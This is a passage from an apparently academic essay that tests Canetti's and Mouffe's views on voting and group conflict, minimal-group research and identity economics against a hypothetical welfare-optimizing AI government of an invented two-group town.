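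Such a crowd always wants to grow, and it soon breaks up if it stops growing or lacks a goal. Canetti thought it lasts most surely when it faces a second crowd of about the same strength. Each then holds the other together, as two sets of supporters do at a match. He called this a double crowd. In war, its deadliest form, each side tries to be the larger crowd of the living and to turn the other into a heap of dead.

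In *Crowds and Power*, Canetti describes a two-party parliament as a double crowd that has renounced killing. He imagines one party with 360 members and another with 240. Everyone knows these numbers beforehand, but that "is not enough", because the two sides measure themselves against each other only in the actual vote. The count then ends the battle, on the assumption that 360 people would have beaten 240.

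Canetti denied that anyone has ever really believed a decision to be wiser because more people voted for it. The losers still think they are right. They accept the result because they admit defeat, which is easy because nobody will punish them for having opposed it. They also expect to fight many more battles without being killed in any of them. He thought the same reasoning explained why people treat the ballot boxes and the count in elections as almost sacred, and wrote that anyone who falsifies the figures "lets death in again without knowing it".

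Canetti's evidence comes mostly from myths, ancient inscriptions and travellers' reports, which he chose to fit his argument. His assumption that the side with more votes would win a fight also fits real elections badly. A frail pensioner's vote counts as much as a soldier's, and in 2016 Donald Trump won the US presidency with nearly three million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton. Most Americans accepted the result because those were the rules, without asking who would have won a fight.

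Events four years later fit Canetti's remark about falsified figures much better. On 6 January 2021 a crowd broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Trump's defeat. Many in the crowd believed that his opponents had stolen the election, so for them the count had not ended the fight. A count seems to settle a dispute only among people who trust it, and they did not trust this one, although it was accurate.

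One can also believe that voting replaces violence without accepting any theory of crowds. In *Socialism*, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that democracy "seeks to extirpate revolution", because people need peace to achieve their economic aims. This version suits an optimizer better than Canetti's. If peace is valuable because it makes people better off, an AI government can include it in W and choose whichever procedure best preserves it, which may be a vote.

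### What Mouffe takes from the comparison

In *For an Agonistic Pluralism*, the republished introduction to her 1993 book *The Return of the Political*, Mouffe (2020) uses Canetti to explain what democratic institutions are for. She was writing soon after the fall of Communism in Europe, when ethnic and nationalist conflicts had surprised liberals who expected democracy to spread smoothly. She argues that since nobody can abolish hostility, it is better to give it a political outlet, and her example of one is Canetti's parliament.

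She infers that an important job of parties is to express the divisions in a society and the conflict of wills between its members. If they fail, the conflicts will take forms that are harder to manage democratically. She thought this was already happening in the West. As the difference between left and right blurred, people lost interest in parties and turned to religious, nationalist or ethnic identities.

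Canetti supports only part of this argument. He gives a reason why losing parties accept a vote count, but he does not show that distinct parties keep people from identifying with ethnic groups. In the invented town, the two parties might simply be A and B. He also expects less of opponents than Mouffe does. Her adversaries accept each other's right to defend their ideas, whereas his members of parliament only have to refrain from killing each other and trust the other side to do the same.

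Lorente Martínez (2025), in *Masa y metamorfosis*, a study of Canetti's thought, acknowledges Mouffe's reading but emphasizes how little difference Canetti thought parliaments had made. Canetti thought that every command, however mild now, began as a death threat and leaves a painful "sting" in whoever obeys it. On Lorente Martínez's reading, parliament excludes killing but remains a place of power, and its orders still carry a suppressed form of that threat. So B's residents might admit defeat on the night of a vote and still resent, for years, what the winners then order them to do. An AI government would also issue orders, but to people who had never had the vote.

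### Whether a computed result could end the dispute

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer called Multivac interviews one citizen and then decides who will run the country for the next year. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the story to ask why a sophisticated AI system should not replace voting. They support using AI to summarize what people think, so that citizens can understand each other and find common ground, but oppose making those summaries binding.

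One of their reasons is that there may be no single collective will for the computer to find. In their example, seven voters rank three options. Four rank them a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If only first choices count, a wins with four votes. If a first place is worth two points and a second place one, b wins with 9 points, against 8 for a and 4 for c. A system that knew all seven rankings still couldn't determine a winner until someone chose a rule. Elections need a rule too, but the parties know it before they start to compete.

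Revel and Pénigaud also argue that people can give informed consent only to rules they understand. Anyone can understand "one person, one vote", but not how a language model combines thousands of written opinions, which nobody can follow. This is less of a problem for a simple sum like W, since the government could publish every utility and let people check the addition. But people could not check in the same way whether the clinic was really worth 5 to the first resident. The paper adds that citizens cannot hold a model morally responsible for its decisions, and that if they thought it superintelligent, they might feel unqualified to challenge it. Citizens could still hold the people who chose W responsible, though that would not help much with a decision none of them had foreseen.

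Canetti's account suggests an objection that would still apply to a perfectly transparent system. Suppose the town's AI estimates that 58 of the 100 residents want only A's emblem on the town hall and 42 want both. Everyone cares equally, so the option with more supporters also produces more total welfare, and the AI puts up A's emblem. Suppose instead that the residents campaign for a month and then vote 58 to 42 for A's emblem alone. The outcome is the same, but if Canetti is right that knowing the numbers is not enough, only the vote could end the dispute.

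Better predictions would not remove this difference. Revel and Pénigaud cite an experiment in which simulated people, based on long interviews with real ones, reproduced human behaviour with 85 percent accuracy. Even if the town's AI were 100 percent accurate, the 42 could say that nobody had beaten them. They had no chance to win anyone over, and they have no next contest to prepare for. A vote also stands until the next one, whereas the AI could revise its estimate every night, and residents who knew this would have a reason to keep protesting in case it changed.

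The 58 would be in a strange position too, because they would have won without doing anything together. Some of them might not know which side they were on until the emblem went up. Revel and Pénigaud point out that members of a citizens' assembly, a cross-section of the population that may deliberate for months, form bonds and take responsibility for what they propose. People who contribute to an AI summary never become a group in this way, and neither would the 58.

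Canetti overstates the need for an actual count. In the British House of Commons, members first shout "aye" or "no", and they hold a formal vote only if someone challenges the Speaker's judgement of which side has won. Losing sides often let the matter go. They seem to need the power to insist on a count, though they may rarely use it. An AI government could give residents this power by letting any group that disputed an estimate demand a binding ballot. But voters would then be choosing the policy on those questions, so the government would no longer be purely welfare-optimizing.

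A defender of AI government might also reply that courts and lotteries settle disputes every day without counting supporters. They do, but a court case is still a contest in which both sides present their arguments, and the loser usually gets reasons and a chance to appeal. An AI could offer all of this, and it would then be doing more than computing an estimate. Even so, courts often fail to settle conflicts between large groups. The US Supreme Court ruled on abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but opponents campaigned against the ruling for almost fifty years, until the court overturned it in 2022.

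Lotteries are a better counterexample. After an election for a seat in Virginia's House of Delegates ended in a tie, officials drew a name from a bowl in January 2018. The draw kept the Republicans in control of the chamber, and the losing candidate conceded a few days later. The two candidates had fought a campaign, but chance decided the result. People can accept a lottery because they can see that it favours nobody, and because losing it implies nothing about the loser. If the AI instead decides for A by calculating welfare, B's residents learn that the government considered their loss and found that it mattered less than A's gain. The AI could avoid this by drawing lots for the emblem, and if it measured resentment well, it might find that a draw had the highest expected total welfare.

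Courts also get much of their authority from earlier votes, because judges apply laws that elected legislatures have passed. Residents could give an AI government similar authority by campaigning and voting on W itself. Its decisions would then apply a rule they had chosen, and the losers could try to change the rule at the next vote. But A outnumbers B by 60 to 40, and if people vote by group, A will win every time. In Canetti's account, losers accept defeat partly because they can look forward to other battles, and he does not say what they will do if they expect to lose those too. B might then be better off with the calculation, since a sum of utilities can favour a minority that feels more strongly.

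## Whether every "we" needs a "they"

If every group needed an enemy, the most a government could do for the invented town would be to redirect its residents' hatred. Readers can easily take Mouffe to believe this, because her work touches on three different claims about groups:

- The difference claim: an identity requires a difference. Being a member of B means something only if there is something that being a member of B is not.
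- The outside-group claim: a group requires an actual group of other people outside it.
- The hostility claim: a group requires hostility towards that outside group.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. Islanders who have never met anyone else still differ from seals and from their own ancestors, but they have no outside group. Two neighbouring villages each have an outside group in the other, but they may get on well.

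Mouffe asserts the difference claim and the outside-group claim. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict* she writes that an "us" can exist only by being marked off from a "them", and concludes that a consensus without exclusion is impossible. She adds that creating a people requires defining an adversary, who is someone to fight and so more than a neighbour, but less than an enemy. She rejects the hostility claim, because she holds that a we–they relation need not be antagonistic, although it can always become so.

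In her view, a we–they relation turns antagonistic when people start to see a difference as a threat to their identity or existence. B's residents, for example, have always known that A's residents speak another language. If A's councillors then propose to hold all public business in that language, people in B may conclude that A wants them to stop being B. Because antagonism depends on what people perceive, a false rumour of such a plan can have the same effect as a real one.

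Mouffe took the idea of enmity from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defined the political by the distinction between friend and enemy. In her 1993 introduction, she says she wants to think "with Schmitt, against Schmitt", using his insights to strengthen liberal democracy against his criticisms of it.

### The constitutive outside

Mouffe's argument that a "we" needs a "they" relies on the constitutive outside, a term the American scholar Henry Staten coined to cover several of Derrida's ideas. Derrida started from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that words get their meaning from contrasts with other words. "Warm" would mean something different in a language that had no word for "hot". Derrida inferred that what a term excludes helps to make it what it is, which is the sense in which the outside is constitutive. He also inferred that no identity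 is complete, because each depends on something it cannot include. Mouffe adds that people often construct such differences as hierarchies, for example between men and women or white and black.

The idea is plausible for many groups. In a village where everyone has always spoken the same language, nobody thinks of its speakers as a group, but people may start to when speakers of another language move in. Mouffe argued in 1993 that Western democracy had defined itself against Communism and that its meaning blurred when Communism collapsed. She thought the radical right was quicker than other parties to cast immigrants as the new enemy. The history of NATO gives her mixed support. The Soviet Union, which NATO was founded to oppose, dissolved in 1991, and the alliance not only survived but grew from 16 members to 32. But many of the new members joined because they feared Russia.

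The argument is weakest in its step from words to groups. "Warm" needs other words to have its meaning, but it doesn't follow that a group needs other groups. *In search of community*, by the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini, points out that a boundary requires only that something could be on the other side. Suppose a club admits anyone who can swim. If everyone in town learns to swim, the rule still means something, although it no longer keeps anybody out. The difference claim therefore supports only the conclusion that outsiders must be possible, while Mouffe's argument requires that they exist.

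Tanesini also doubts that people always draw a boundary when they say "we". "She is just like us" may well imply that we set the standard and she has met it, but "We are just like her" can acknowledge that she has a claim on us. Tanesini's example is the film *Torch Song Trilogy*, in which a gay man says the Jewish prayer for the dead at his lover's grave and tells his outraged mother that he is doing exactly what she is doing at her husband's. He is asking her to see them as fellow mourners. Tanesini accepts that such appeals can fail, but accuses Mouffe of treating a possible failure as a necessary one. Mouffe could answer that a state has to decide who may vote and who must pay taxes, which acknowledgement alone does not settle. That would support her claim only for states, though she makes it about every political "we".

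### Abizadeh's objection and a reply

In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?* (2005), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that a political community could include everyone. He starts with two arguments about individuals. Hegel argued that I can see myself as a self only if someone I recognize as a self recognizes me too, and Charles Taylor argued that I develop a sense of who I am only in dialogue. Abizadeh replies that extending these arguments to groups commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A club may admit only people whom a member has nominated, but that doesn't mean another club must nominate the club itself. If a group needs recognition, its own members can provide it, and they can also have the dialogue among themselves.

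Mouffe relies on neither argument. Abizadeh objects that she confuses difference with alterity, the existence of a separate other. He points out that even when a group contrasts itself with actual people, those people need not be outsiders. They may overlap with the group, belong to it entirely, or include it. Bavarians, for example, can define themselves by contrast with Germans in general while being Germans themselves.

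Morozov (2019), in *Community Beyond Hegemony?*, replies that Abizadeh treats a political community as a set of individuals, whereas the community in Mouffe's theory excludes positions rather than people. Winning over a leading opponent does not weaken the conflict between positions, and one person may speak for different positions at different times. An opponent who lives in the same country is still outside the community that defines itself against what he stands for. Formal membership also does not guarantee that a person will stay inside. Morozov mentions Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in July 2005 because they mistook him for a terrorist.

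This reply replaces the claim it was meant to defend with the difference claim, which doesn't require an actual group outside. If the "they" is a position such as racism, anti-racists could still have a constitutive outside after the last racist had died, as long as people remembered what racism was.

Morozov also goes further than Mouffe. Following Ernesto Laclau, her co-author, he argues that only antagonism can create a political boundary where no state or natural order has already fixed one. On this view, a true limit separates things that cannot both exist, unlike a neutral limit between things that are just different. But this nearly makes the conclusion true by definition. The border between Norway and Sweden separates two armies, two tax systems and two national identities, yet neither country threatens the other's existence.

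### Humanity, the past and a choir

If all human beings formed a "we", no human group would be left to be its "they". Some people already feel they belong to such a group. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012), in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, asked people how closely they identified with their community, with their country and with people all over the world. Those who identified more with all humanity also cared more about human rights. This doesn't show that the feeling could sustain a world government. People who campaign in humanity's name also usually have human opponents, and Schmitt warned that those who wage war for humanity tend to treat their enemies as less than human. That would make a universal "we" dangerous, but not impossible. Abizadeh claims only that a global identity is conceivable, and says it may face many other obstacles.

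Large groups can also unite against a threat that is not human. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which shows that people can act together without a human adversary. The two countries remained rivals throughout, so the example does not show that acting together makes them one people.

A "we" might also define itself against its own past, as several scholars discussed in *What Is the Other of Europe?* (Prozorov, 2014) argue. Ole Wæver wrote that today's Europe defines itself against the Europe of warring nation-states, which Europeans do not want to become again. Thomas Diez argued that this kind of contrast is usually less hostile than one with foreigners, because people must look for the fault in their own history. Heikki Patomäki gave Germany after Nazism and South Africa after apartheid as examples.

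Later events make the European example less convincing. Diez himself admits that Europeans have gone back to contrasting themselves with Russia, Turkey, Islam and the United States. Pertti Joenniemi thinks the project's success caused this, because once Europeans believed they had overcome their past, they could look down on countries that still seemed to be living in it. Bahar Rumelili adds that speaking of "our past" presupposes an answer to who "we" are. Prozorov concludes that the two kinds of contrast cannot be separated, since anyone who wants to put something in the past has to act against something that exists now, and usually against people attached to it. The new Germany, for example, had to deal with living Nazis.

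The case for separating the two contrasts is stronger than Morozov allows. They usually occur together, but that does not prove that one requires the other, and a person can also reject what she herself used to believe. Morozov imagines a whole society that agrees in condemning its past, and argues that the memory would probably still unsettle its identity and lead some people to look for threats. He may be right, but a probable effect does not show that a "we" necessarily needs an outside group. This matters for the town because residents of A and B could unite around never returning to a time when they fought each other.

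Singing holds a choir together. The people outside it don't form a group, and the singers may never think about them. Nursing has a sharper boundary. Its register excludes people without the training, and nurses sometimes argue with doctors over who may prescribe drugs, but what makes someone a nurse is mostly what she can do for patients. Mouffe could reply that neither group is political. If the council proposed to sell the choir's rehearsal hall, the singers would soon have a "they". But then the claim that every "we" needs a "they" is about political conflict rather than groups in general, and the choir existed before the conflict.

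In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues observed groups forming without a "they" at a summer camp in Oklahoma. They divided 22 boys into two groups and kept each unaware of the other for about the first week, during which both developed leaders, customs and a sense of belonging. Hostility grew when the boys learned about each other and the researchers made them compete for prizes. Although the researchers steered events heavily and both groups were small, two examples are enough to refute the claim that no group can exist without an outside group.

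### The minimal-group experiments

The best-known evidence that "we" can quickly become "us against them" comes from a series of experiments in Bristol. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested whether merely sorting people into groups would make them discriminate. They removed the usual explanations, such as old grudges and direct self-interest. Psychologists call such a group a minimal group because its members share little more than a label.

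The participants were schoolboys aged 14 and 15. Some guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and others said which paintings they preferred without knowing which were by Paul Klee and which by Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned the boys to groups at random, according to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, an open textbook chapter, but told each boy privately that his group was based on his answers. No boy knew who else was in his group.

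Each boy then divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He never gave money to himself. He received a matrix, a table with two rows of points, and had to choose one column. The top number went to one boy and the bottom number to the other. These are five of the columns in one matrix:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a member of his own group | 7 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
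| Points for a member of the other group | 1 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 21 |
| Lead for his own group | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

Moving one column to the right in the full matrix gives a member of the boy's own group 1 more point and a member of the other group 2 more. A boy who only wanted to maximize his own group's points, or the two recipients' combined points, would therefore choose the rightmost column. A boy who wanted equality would choose the column that gives each recipient 13 points. Only a boy who wanted his group to be ahead had a reason to go further left than that.

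Many boys chose the option on the left. In Lumen Learning's textbook example, a boy gives his own group 8 points and the other group 3 when each could have had 13, so his group gives up 5 points. Dixon, a psychology teacher, gives a milder example, in which a boy chooses 12 for his own group and 11 for the other over 17 and 21. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys divided the points about equally. Tajfel and colleagues found that when the boys chose between groups, the total paid to both had very little influence. Their own group's earnings had some influence, but their clearest aim was to widen its lead.

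The experiments show less about human nature than this result suggests. Many of the boys' choices were compromises between favouring their own group and being fair. The boys knew almost nothing about the recipients except which group they were in, so they may have assumed that they were supposed to use this information, as in a team game. Tajfel and colleagues first suggested that the boys were following a norm about how to treat other groups. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), Tajfel and Turner instead proposed that people get part of their self-respect from their groups and therefore want those groups to compare well with others. This gives people a motive to compare themselves with another group, but it doesn't mean they need an outside group to have one of their own.

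The experiments could not have tested that condition either, because they always presented two groups. *The minimal group paradigm* (Hartstone and Augoustinos, 1995) compared two groups with three. It found the usual favouritism with two groups but not with three, which suggests that some of the rivalry came from the either-or division. Mouffe's we–they relation also has two sides, but a resident of the town may be a B speaker, a tenant and a nurse, and face a different set of people in each role.

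The basic effect has otherwise held up well. Researchers had run more than 20 variants by the mid-1980s, and in some of them people showed favouritism even when told that a coin toss had decided the groups. It is less clear how widespread the effect is, because much of the early research used students and schoolchildren in Western countries. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study designed to test this with more than 200 participants in each of more than 50 nations. The study compares the favouritism people show to a minimal group with what they show to a first cousin and to someone from their own country.

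### Favouritism as an exchange of favours

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi offered a rival explanation. The boys in Bristol could not pay themselves, but each would receive whatever the others gave him. If a boy expected members of his own group to favour each other, he might favour them in return. Yamagishi and his colleagues tested this by telling some participants that they would receive a fixed payment whatever the others chose. These participants did not favour their own group. In later experiments, the favouritism also depended on whether the recipient knew which group the giver belonged to. A recipient who doesn't know this has no reason to treat the gift as a favour within the group.

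Expected favours explain why people give more to their own group, but not why some boys moved left in the matrix. A boy who hoped for generosity in return should have given members of his group 17 points rather than 8. Choosing 8 and 3 makes sense only if he cared about the comparison itself, or thought the others would admire him for helping the group to win. So Yamagishi's explanation probably accounts for only some of the favouritism. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of research using economic games, likewise finds it unclear how much of the favouritism comes from caring more about the group's welfare and how much from expecting its members to behave better.

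The difference matters for a government. If B's residents favour each other because they expect help only from each other, they may stop once they can also rely on people in A. But reliable help from A would not satisfy residents who want B to be ahead.

### In-group love and out-group hate

Even the boys who chose 8 and 3 may not have disliked the other group. Marilynn Brewer (1999), in *Ingroup love or outgroup hate*, separates attachment to one's own group from hostility to others. She argues against an older theory, which she traces to the sociologist William Graham Sumner. It held that scarcity forced people to band together and fight, so loyalty to the group and aggression towards outsiders developed together. On that theory, people who faced no conflict or scarcity would have little of either.

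Brewer thinks that attachment to one's own group comes first and that hostility to outsiders needs further causes. Part of her evidence comes from a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she carried out with Donald Campbell. Almost all the groups rated themselves as more trustworthy, friendly and honest than others. But the groups with the highest opinions of themselves kept no more distance from outsiders than the rest. If loyalty and hostility always went together, those groups should have kept more.

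Experiments can more directly separate loyalty to one's own group from hatred of another. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) gave members of competing groups some money, which they could keep or pay into either of two pools. Both pools benefited the player's own group equally, but one also took money from the other group. Contributors overwhelmingly chose the pool that harmed nobody. When only the harmful pool was available, people paid into it more often than when they had both options, so someone who saw only that version might have mistaken loyalty for hatred.

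People are also more reluctant to distribute harm unequally than to distribute benefits unequally. In *Categorization Is Not Enough*, Mummendey and colleagues (1992) had members of minimal groups divide up periods of unpleasant noise instead of money. The usual favouritism disappeared, except among people who believed their group was smaller or had lower status. That exception could matter in the town, where B is the smaller group.

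The broadest evidence comes from *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), which combined 212 results from experiments in which people could help others by giving up something themselves. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by a modest 0.32 standard deviations on average. If one person faces a member of their own group and another faces an outsider, the first will be the more cooperative about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no favouritism.

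Balliet and colleagues also tested Yamagishi's theory. As it predicts, favouritism was stronger when people depended on each other's choices and when both sides knew each other's group. But a slight preference remained even when one person divided money and could expect nothing back, which fits Tajfel and Turner better. To separate love of one's own group from hate of the other, they compared how people treated their own group, the other group and strangers whose group they did not know. People were more generous to their own group than to these strangers, but they did not treat the other group worse than the strangers. Romano and colleagues (2021), in *National Parochialism Is Ubiquitous across 42 Nations*, later found that people cooperated more with their compatriots, to a similar degree, in all the regions they studied. Favouring one's own side therefore seems very common, even though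 hostility isn't a normal part of it.

But favouritism can still cause harm. If A's residents hire only each other, a resident of B stays unemployed whether they hate him or have merely forgotten him. Laboratory groups also have no history of violence or humiliation, so Weisel and Böhm (2015) repeated the two-pool experiment with football fans and supporters of political parties. Most people still avoided actively harming the other side, except when it was a group they opposed on moral grounds.

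### When difference turns into enmity

That exception fits Mouffe's warning that opponents who see their conflict as one between non-negotiable moral values are more likely to become enemies. Her condition has broader support too. Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006), in *Intergroup Threat and Outgroup Attitudes*, combined 95 samples and found that people who felt more threatened by another group also had more negative attitudes towards it. This was true of threats to their values and way of life as well as to their safety or income. Most of these results are correlations, and people who already dislike a group may be quicker to see it as a threat. But these results and the summer camp both fit Brewer's view that hostility needs a further cause.

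Freud's remark about rival neighbours suggests that the size of a difference does not reliably predict whether people will find it threatening. Figlio goes further in *The dread of sameness*, arguing that people unconsciously hate being alike and invent differences to escape it. His evidence comes mainly from psychoanalytic theory and patients' dreams, so it cannot establish a general law.

The evidence supports the difference claim, which is almost a truism, and contradicts the hostility claim. The outside-group claim is false of groups in general, although it is often true of groups that form around a dispute, as A and B did over the town hall. Mouffe's argument requires only the possibility that a difference will become a threat, which is less than she asserts. No government can rule out that possibility, but it may be remote, and its likelihood depends partly on what the government does.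 A welfare-optimizing AI government could keep the peace without abolishing A and B, but it would have to notice when one of its decisions led B's residents to believe that they had no future as B.

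## What a welfare calculation does with group pride and rivalry

An economist can reply to Mouffe by putting identity into the utility function. If B's residents suffer when the town hall shows only A's emblem, their utilities fall, and a welfare-optimizing AI government will count that loss along with their incomes and health. Mouffe's criticism would then apply only to versions of the aggregative model that leave out group pride.

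### Identity in the utility function

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, worked out how to do this. In standard economics, a person's utility depends on what she does and what other people do. They added her identity, or self-image:

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

Here aⱼ stands for person j's own actions, a₋ⱼ for everyone else's, and Iⱼ for her identity. Her identity depends on the social categories she belongs to, such as "woman" or "lawyer", and on the status of those categories. It also depends on how well she fits the ideal for her category, and on whether she and others follow its prescriptions, the rules for how its members should behave. When someone else breaks a prescription, Iⱼ can fall even though her income and health stay the same.

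Some of their evidence is everyday behaviour, such as graduates giving money to their own university rather than to whichever one would make the best use of it. They also telephoned 70 households in Fremont, California, and described a male carpenter who baits a new female colleague. Of those who answered, 84 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that he felt less masculine with a woman doing the same job. But just as many thought he was afraid that he and his friends could no longer joke around, so the survey doesn't isolate identity as the cause.

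In their simplest model, everyone thinks of themselves as Green, and Greens are supposed to do Activity One. Person Two would rather do Activity Two. If she does, she gains utility V from doing what she likes but loses Iₛ because she is no longer acting like a Green. Person One loses Iₒ from seeing her do it. He can restore his self-image by punishing her, which lowers his utility by c and hers by L.

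Suppose V is 10, Iₛ is 2, Iₒ is 3, c is 1 and L is 9. Person Two would gain 8 from doing what she likes if nobody punished her, but would end up at −1 if Person One did. Since he loses less from punishing her than from the offence, she expects him to punish her and conforms. He then gets 10 from the activity he likes and she gets nothing, so the total is 10. If a government taxes punishment heavily enough to stop it, she does what she likes and the total rises to 10 + 10 − 2 − 3 = 15.

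But if Person One is more easily offended, and Iₒ is 9, the total under the tax is only 9. The government would then do better to leave the threat in place, simply because he takes more offense. Akerlof and Kranton connect this to a problem the economist Amartya Sen described in 1970: no policy can protect one person from discomfort at another's choice and also protect her from his response.

Identity economics also partly addresses Mouffe's complaint that economists take preferences as given. Akerlof and Kranton write that politics is "often a battle over identity", in which leaders try to change people's categories and prescriptions. Their examples include Gandhi's Salt March, which sparked an Indian national identity, and the French Revolution, which turned subjects into citizens. But a government that maximizes W has to calculate it using a particular set of identities, and it faces a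 further problem if its own policies change those identities.

### The emblem in numbers

A resident's utility can be split into two terms:

uᵢ = mᵢ + sᵢ

The material term mᵢ covers income, health and services, and sᵢ covers the standing of the resident's group in the town. The choice of emblem doesn't affect mᵢ, so only sᵢ matters here. Suppose each resident gains 5 when the town hall shows only her own group's emblem and loses 5 when it shows only the other's:

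W(A's emblem) = 60 × 5 − 40 × 5 = +100

W(B's emblem) = 40 × 5 − 60 × 5 = −100

The AI puts up A's emblem. If the residents care equally about street names and public holidays, A will win those disputes too.

Now suppose that B's residents feel twice as strongly, and gain or lose 10:

W(A's emblem) = 60 × 5 − 40 × 10 = −100

W(B's emblem) = 40 × 10 − 60 × 5 = +100

The minority wins, as it will whenever its members' feelings exceed 7.5. This seems fair if, say, B's language is dying out and the emblem means more to its speakers. But the calculation also rewards anger, so B's leaders have a reason to keep their members angry and A's leaders have a reason to make theirs angrier. If the feelings of A's residents rise from 5 to 7, A's emblem scores 420 − 400 = +20, and the town returns to the emblem it started with, though its residents are now much angrier.

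The residents could also exaggerate. Economists have designed rules under which people do best by being honest, such as the auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI methods for designing economic rules, describes a family of auctions that extends this idea. When the same principle is applied to a public decision, a person pays only if her report changes the outcome, and she pays the amount everyone else loses from that change.

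This rule works badly when a group lies together. Suppose everyone's true feeling is 5, but all 40 of B's residents report 10. B wins by 400 to 300. If any one of them were left out, B would still win by 390 to 300, so no individual changed the outcome and nobody pays anything. The rule only deters people from lying alone, and people who share a grievance are likely to lie together.

If each group had 50 members whose feelings about the emblem all had a strength of 5, either emblem would score 250 − 250 = 0. The AI would be indifferent and could use any rule to break the tie. A town where nobody cared about emblems would also score 0, although the choice would leave nobody there angry.

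### Paying the losers

In the original example, A's residents gain 300 from their emblem and B's lose 200, so A can afford to compensate B if one unit of money is worth one unit of utility to everyone. A's residents could pay 5 to each member of B, which would take 200 in total, or about 3.33 from each member of A. Each of A's residents would still be about 1.67 better off than with a bare wall, and B's residents would break even. The total would remain +100, but nobody would be worse off. Economists find such a result easier to defend because it doesn't require weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

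The deal can fail if B's residents take the offer as an insult. Suppose each of them loses another 5 in standing because the offer suggests that their place in the town is for sale. They would then need 10 each to break even, or 400 in all, but A's residents would pay at most 300, the emblem's total value to them. That is 7.5 for each member of B, so any insult that lowers their standing by more than 2.5 each rules out a deal. If larger offers are also more insulting, and each extra unit of money lowers standing by another unit, no sum will be enough. Experiments in some real conflicts have found that offers of money made people angrier.

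An AI that foresaw the insult could take it into account, but B would not benefit. With the payment of 5 and the insult, A's emblem scores 100 for A and −200 for B, a total of −100. Without any offer, the total is +100, so the AI would put up the emblem and pay nothing.

### Which preferences should count

Some of A's residents may simply be proud of their emblem, while others enjoy keeping B's off the building. Few people would want a government to count that enjoyment in A's favour. Several theorists have therefore proposed filtering preferences before adding them up.

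In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that a government which owes everyone equal consideration should ignore external preferences. *Preference*, an online note on utilitarianism from BLTC Research, gives his reason as avoiding "double counting". One of his examples was the choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose that 40 people want the pool for themselves, 45 want the theatre, and 15 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 45 to 40. If the admirers' preferences count too, the pool wins by 55 to 45 because other people admire the swimmers. When the external preference is contempt, its targets lose because other people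 look down on them.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter that would exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians take account of other people's wishes out of goodwill, which cannot oblige anyone to help satisfy wishes that come from ill will. People do have such preferences. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, a short essay on the research, defines them as a willingness to make others worse off even when doing so harms oneself, and mentions games in which players can destroy each other's money. But B's residents would probably resent losing, so Harsanyi's filter might remove their complaint along with A's gloating.

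In 1986 the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". He contrasted it with rights, which leave preferences alone but block some of their results. One of his arguments was that people may want this filtering themselves, because many have preferences they would rather not have.

In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng separates being happy at another person's welfare from caring about it without becoming any happier. He would count only the happiness, because counting the concern as well would count the other person's welfare more than once. He treats malice the same way. If an emigrant wants group B's emblem kept off a town hall he will never see again, and his mood doesn't depend on it, his wish would count for nothing. But if a resident enjoys seeing group A's emblem standing alone there every morning, her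 pleasure would count in full, even if it comes from spite. A government that maximizes measured welfare would also count spiteful pleasure, since a satisfaction survey doesn't record what people are satisfied about.

A filter's effect on the town depends on what it removes. Suppose each resident gains 5 if her own group's emblem is up and loses 5 if the other group's is. Displaying one emblem then gives the same scores as before, and displaying both gives every resident 5 − 5 = 0.

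| Total welfare | A's emblem alone | Both emblems | B's emblem alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every preference | +100 | 0 | −100 |
| Ignoring dislike of the other group's emblem | +300 | +500 | +200 |
| Ignoring every preference about the town hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI counts everything, it rewards the larger group for wanting to exclude the smaller one. If it ignores only the dislike, it chooses both emblems, which many people would think is right. But Dworkin's definition of external preferences doesn't obviously allow it to ignore only the dislike. A resident who wants her group's emblem on the town hall wants the town to present itself to everyone in a certain way, which is not something she alone will own or do. If that preference is external too, only the last row remains, and the AI is indifferent again.

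Filtering also requires judging people's motives. One of A's residents may say that she finds the building prettier without B's emblem. This sounds like a personal preference, but she might not have it if she thought better of B. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses such cases under the heading "Personal Preferences Based on External Preferences". An AI also cannot always keep the pride and discard the rivalry. In Horowitz's examples of official languages, a law that makes one language official raises its speakers' standing partly by setting it above the others. If standing is relative in this way, removing the comparison leaves no pride to count.

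So counting these preferences rewards domination. But an AI that discarded them all would ignore much of what groups ask for, including official languages, monuments, holidays and apologies. It would consider only material goods such as roads and clinics, and the economist would have given up the reply to Mouffe.

### Weights, rights and long-run effects

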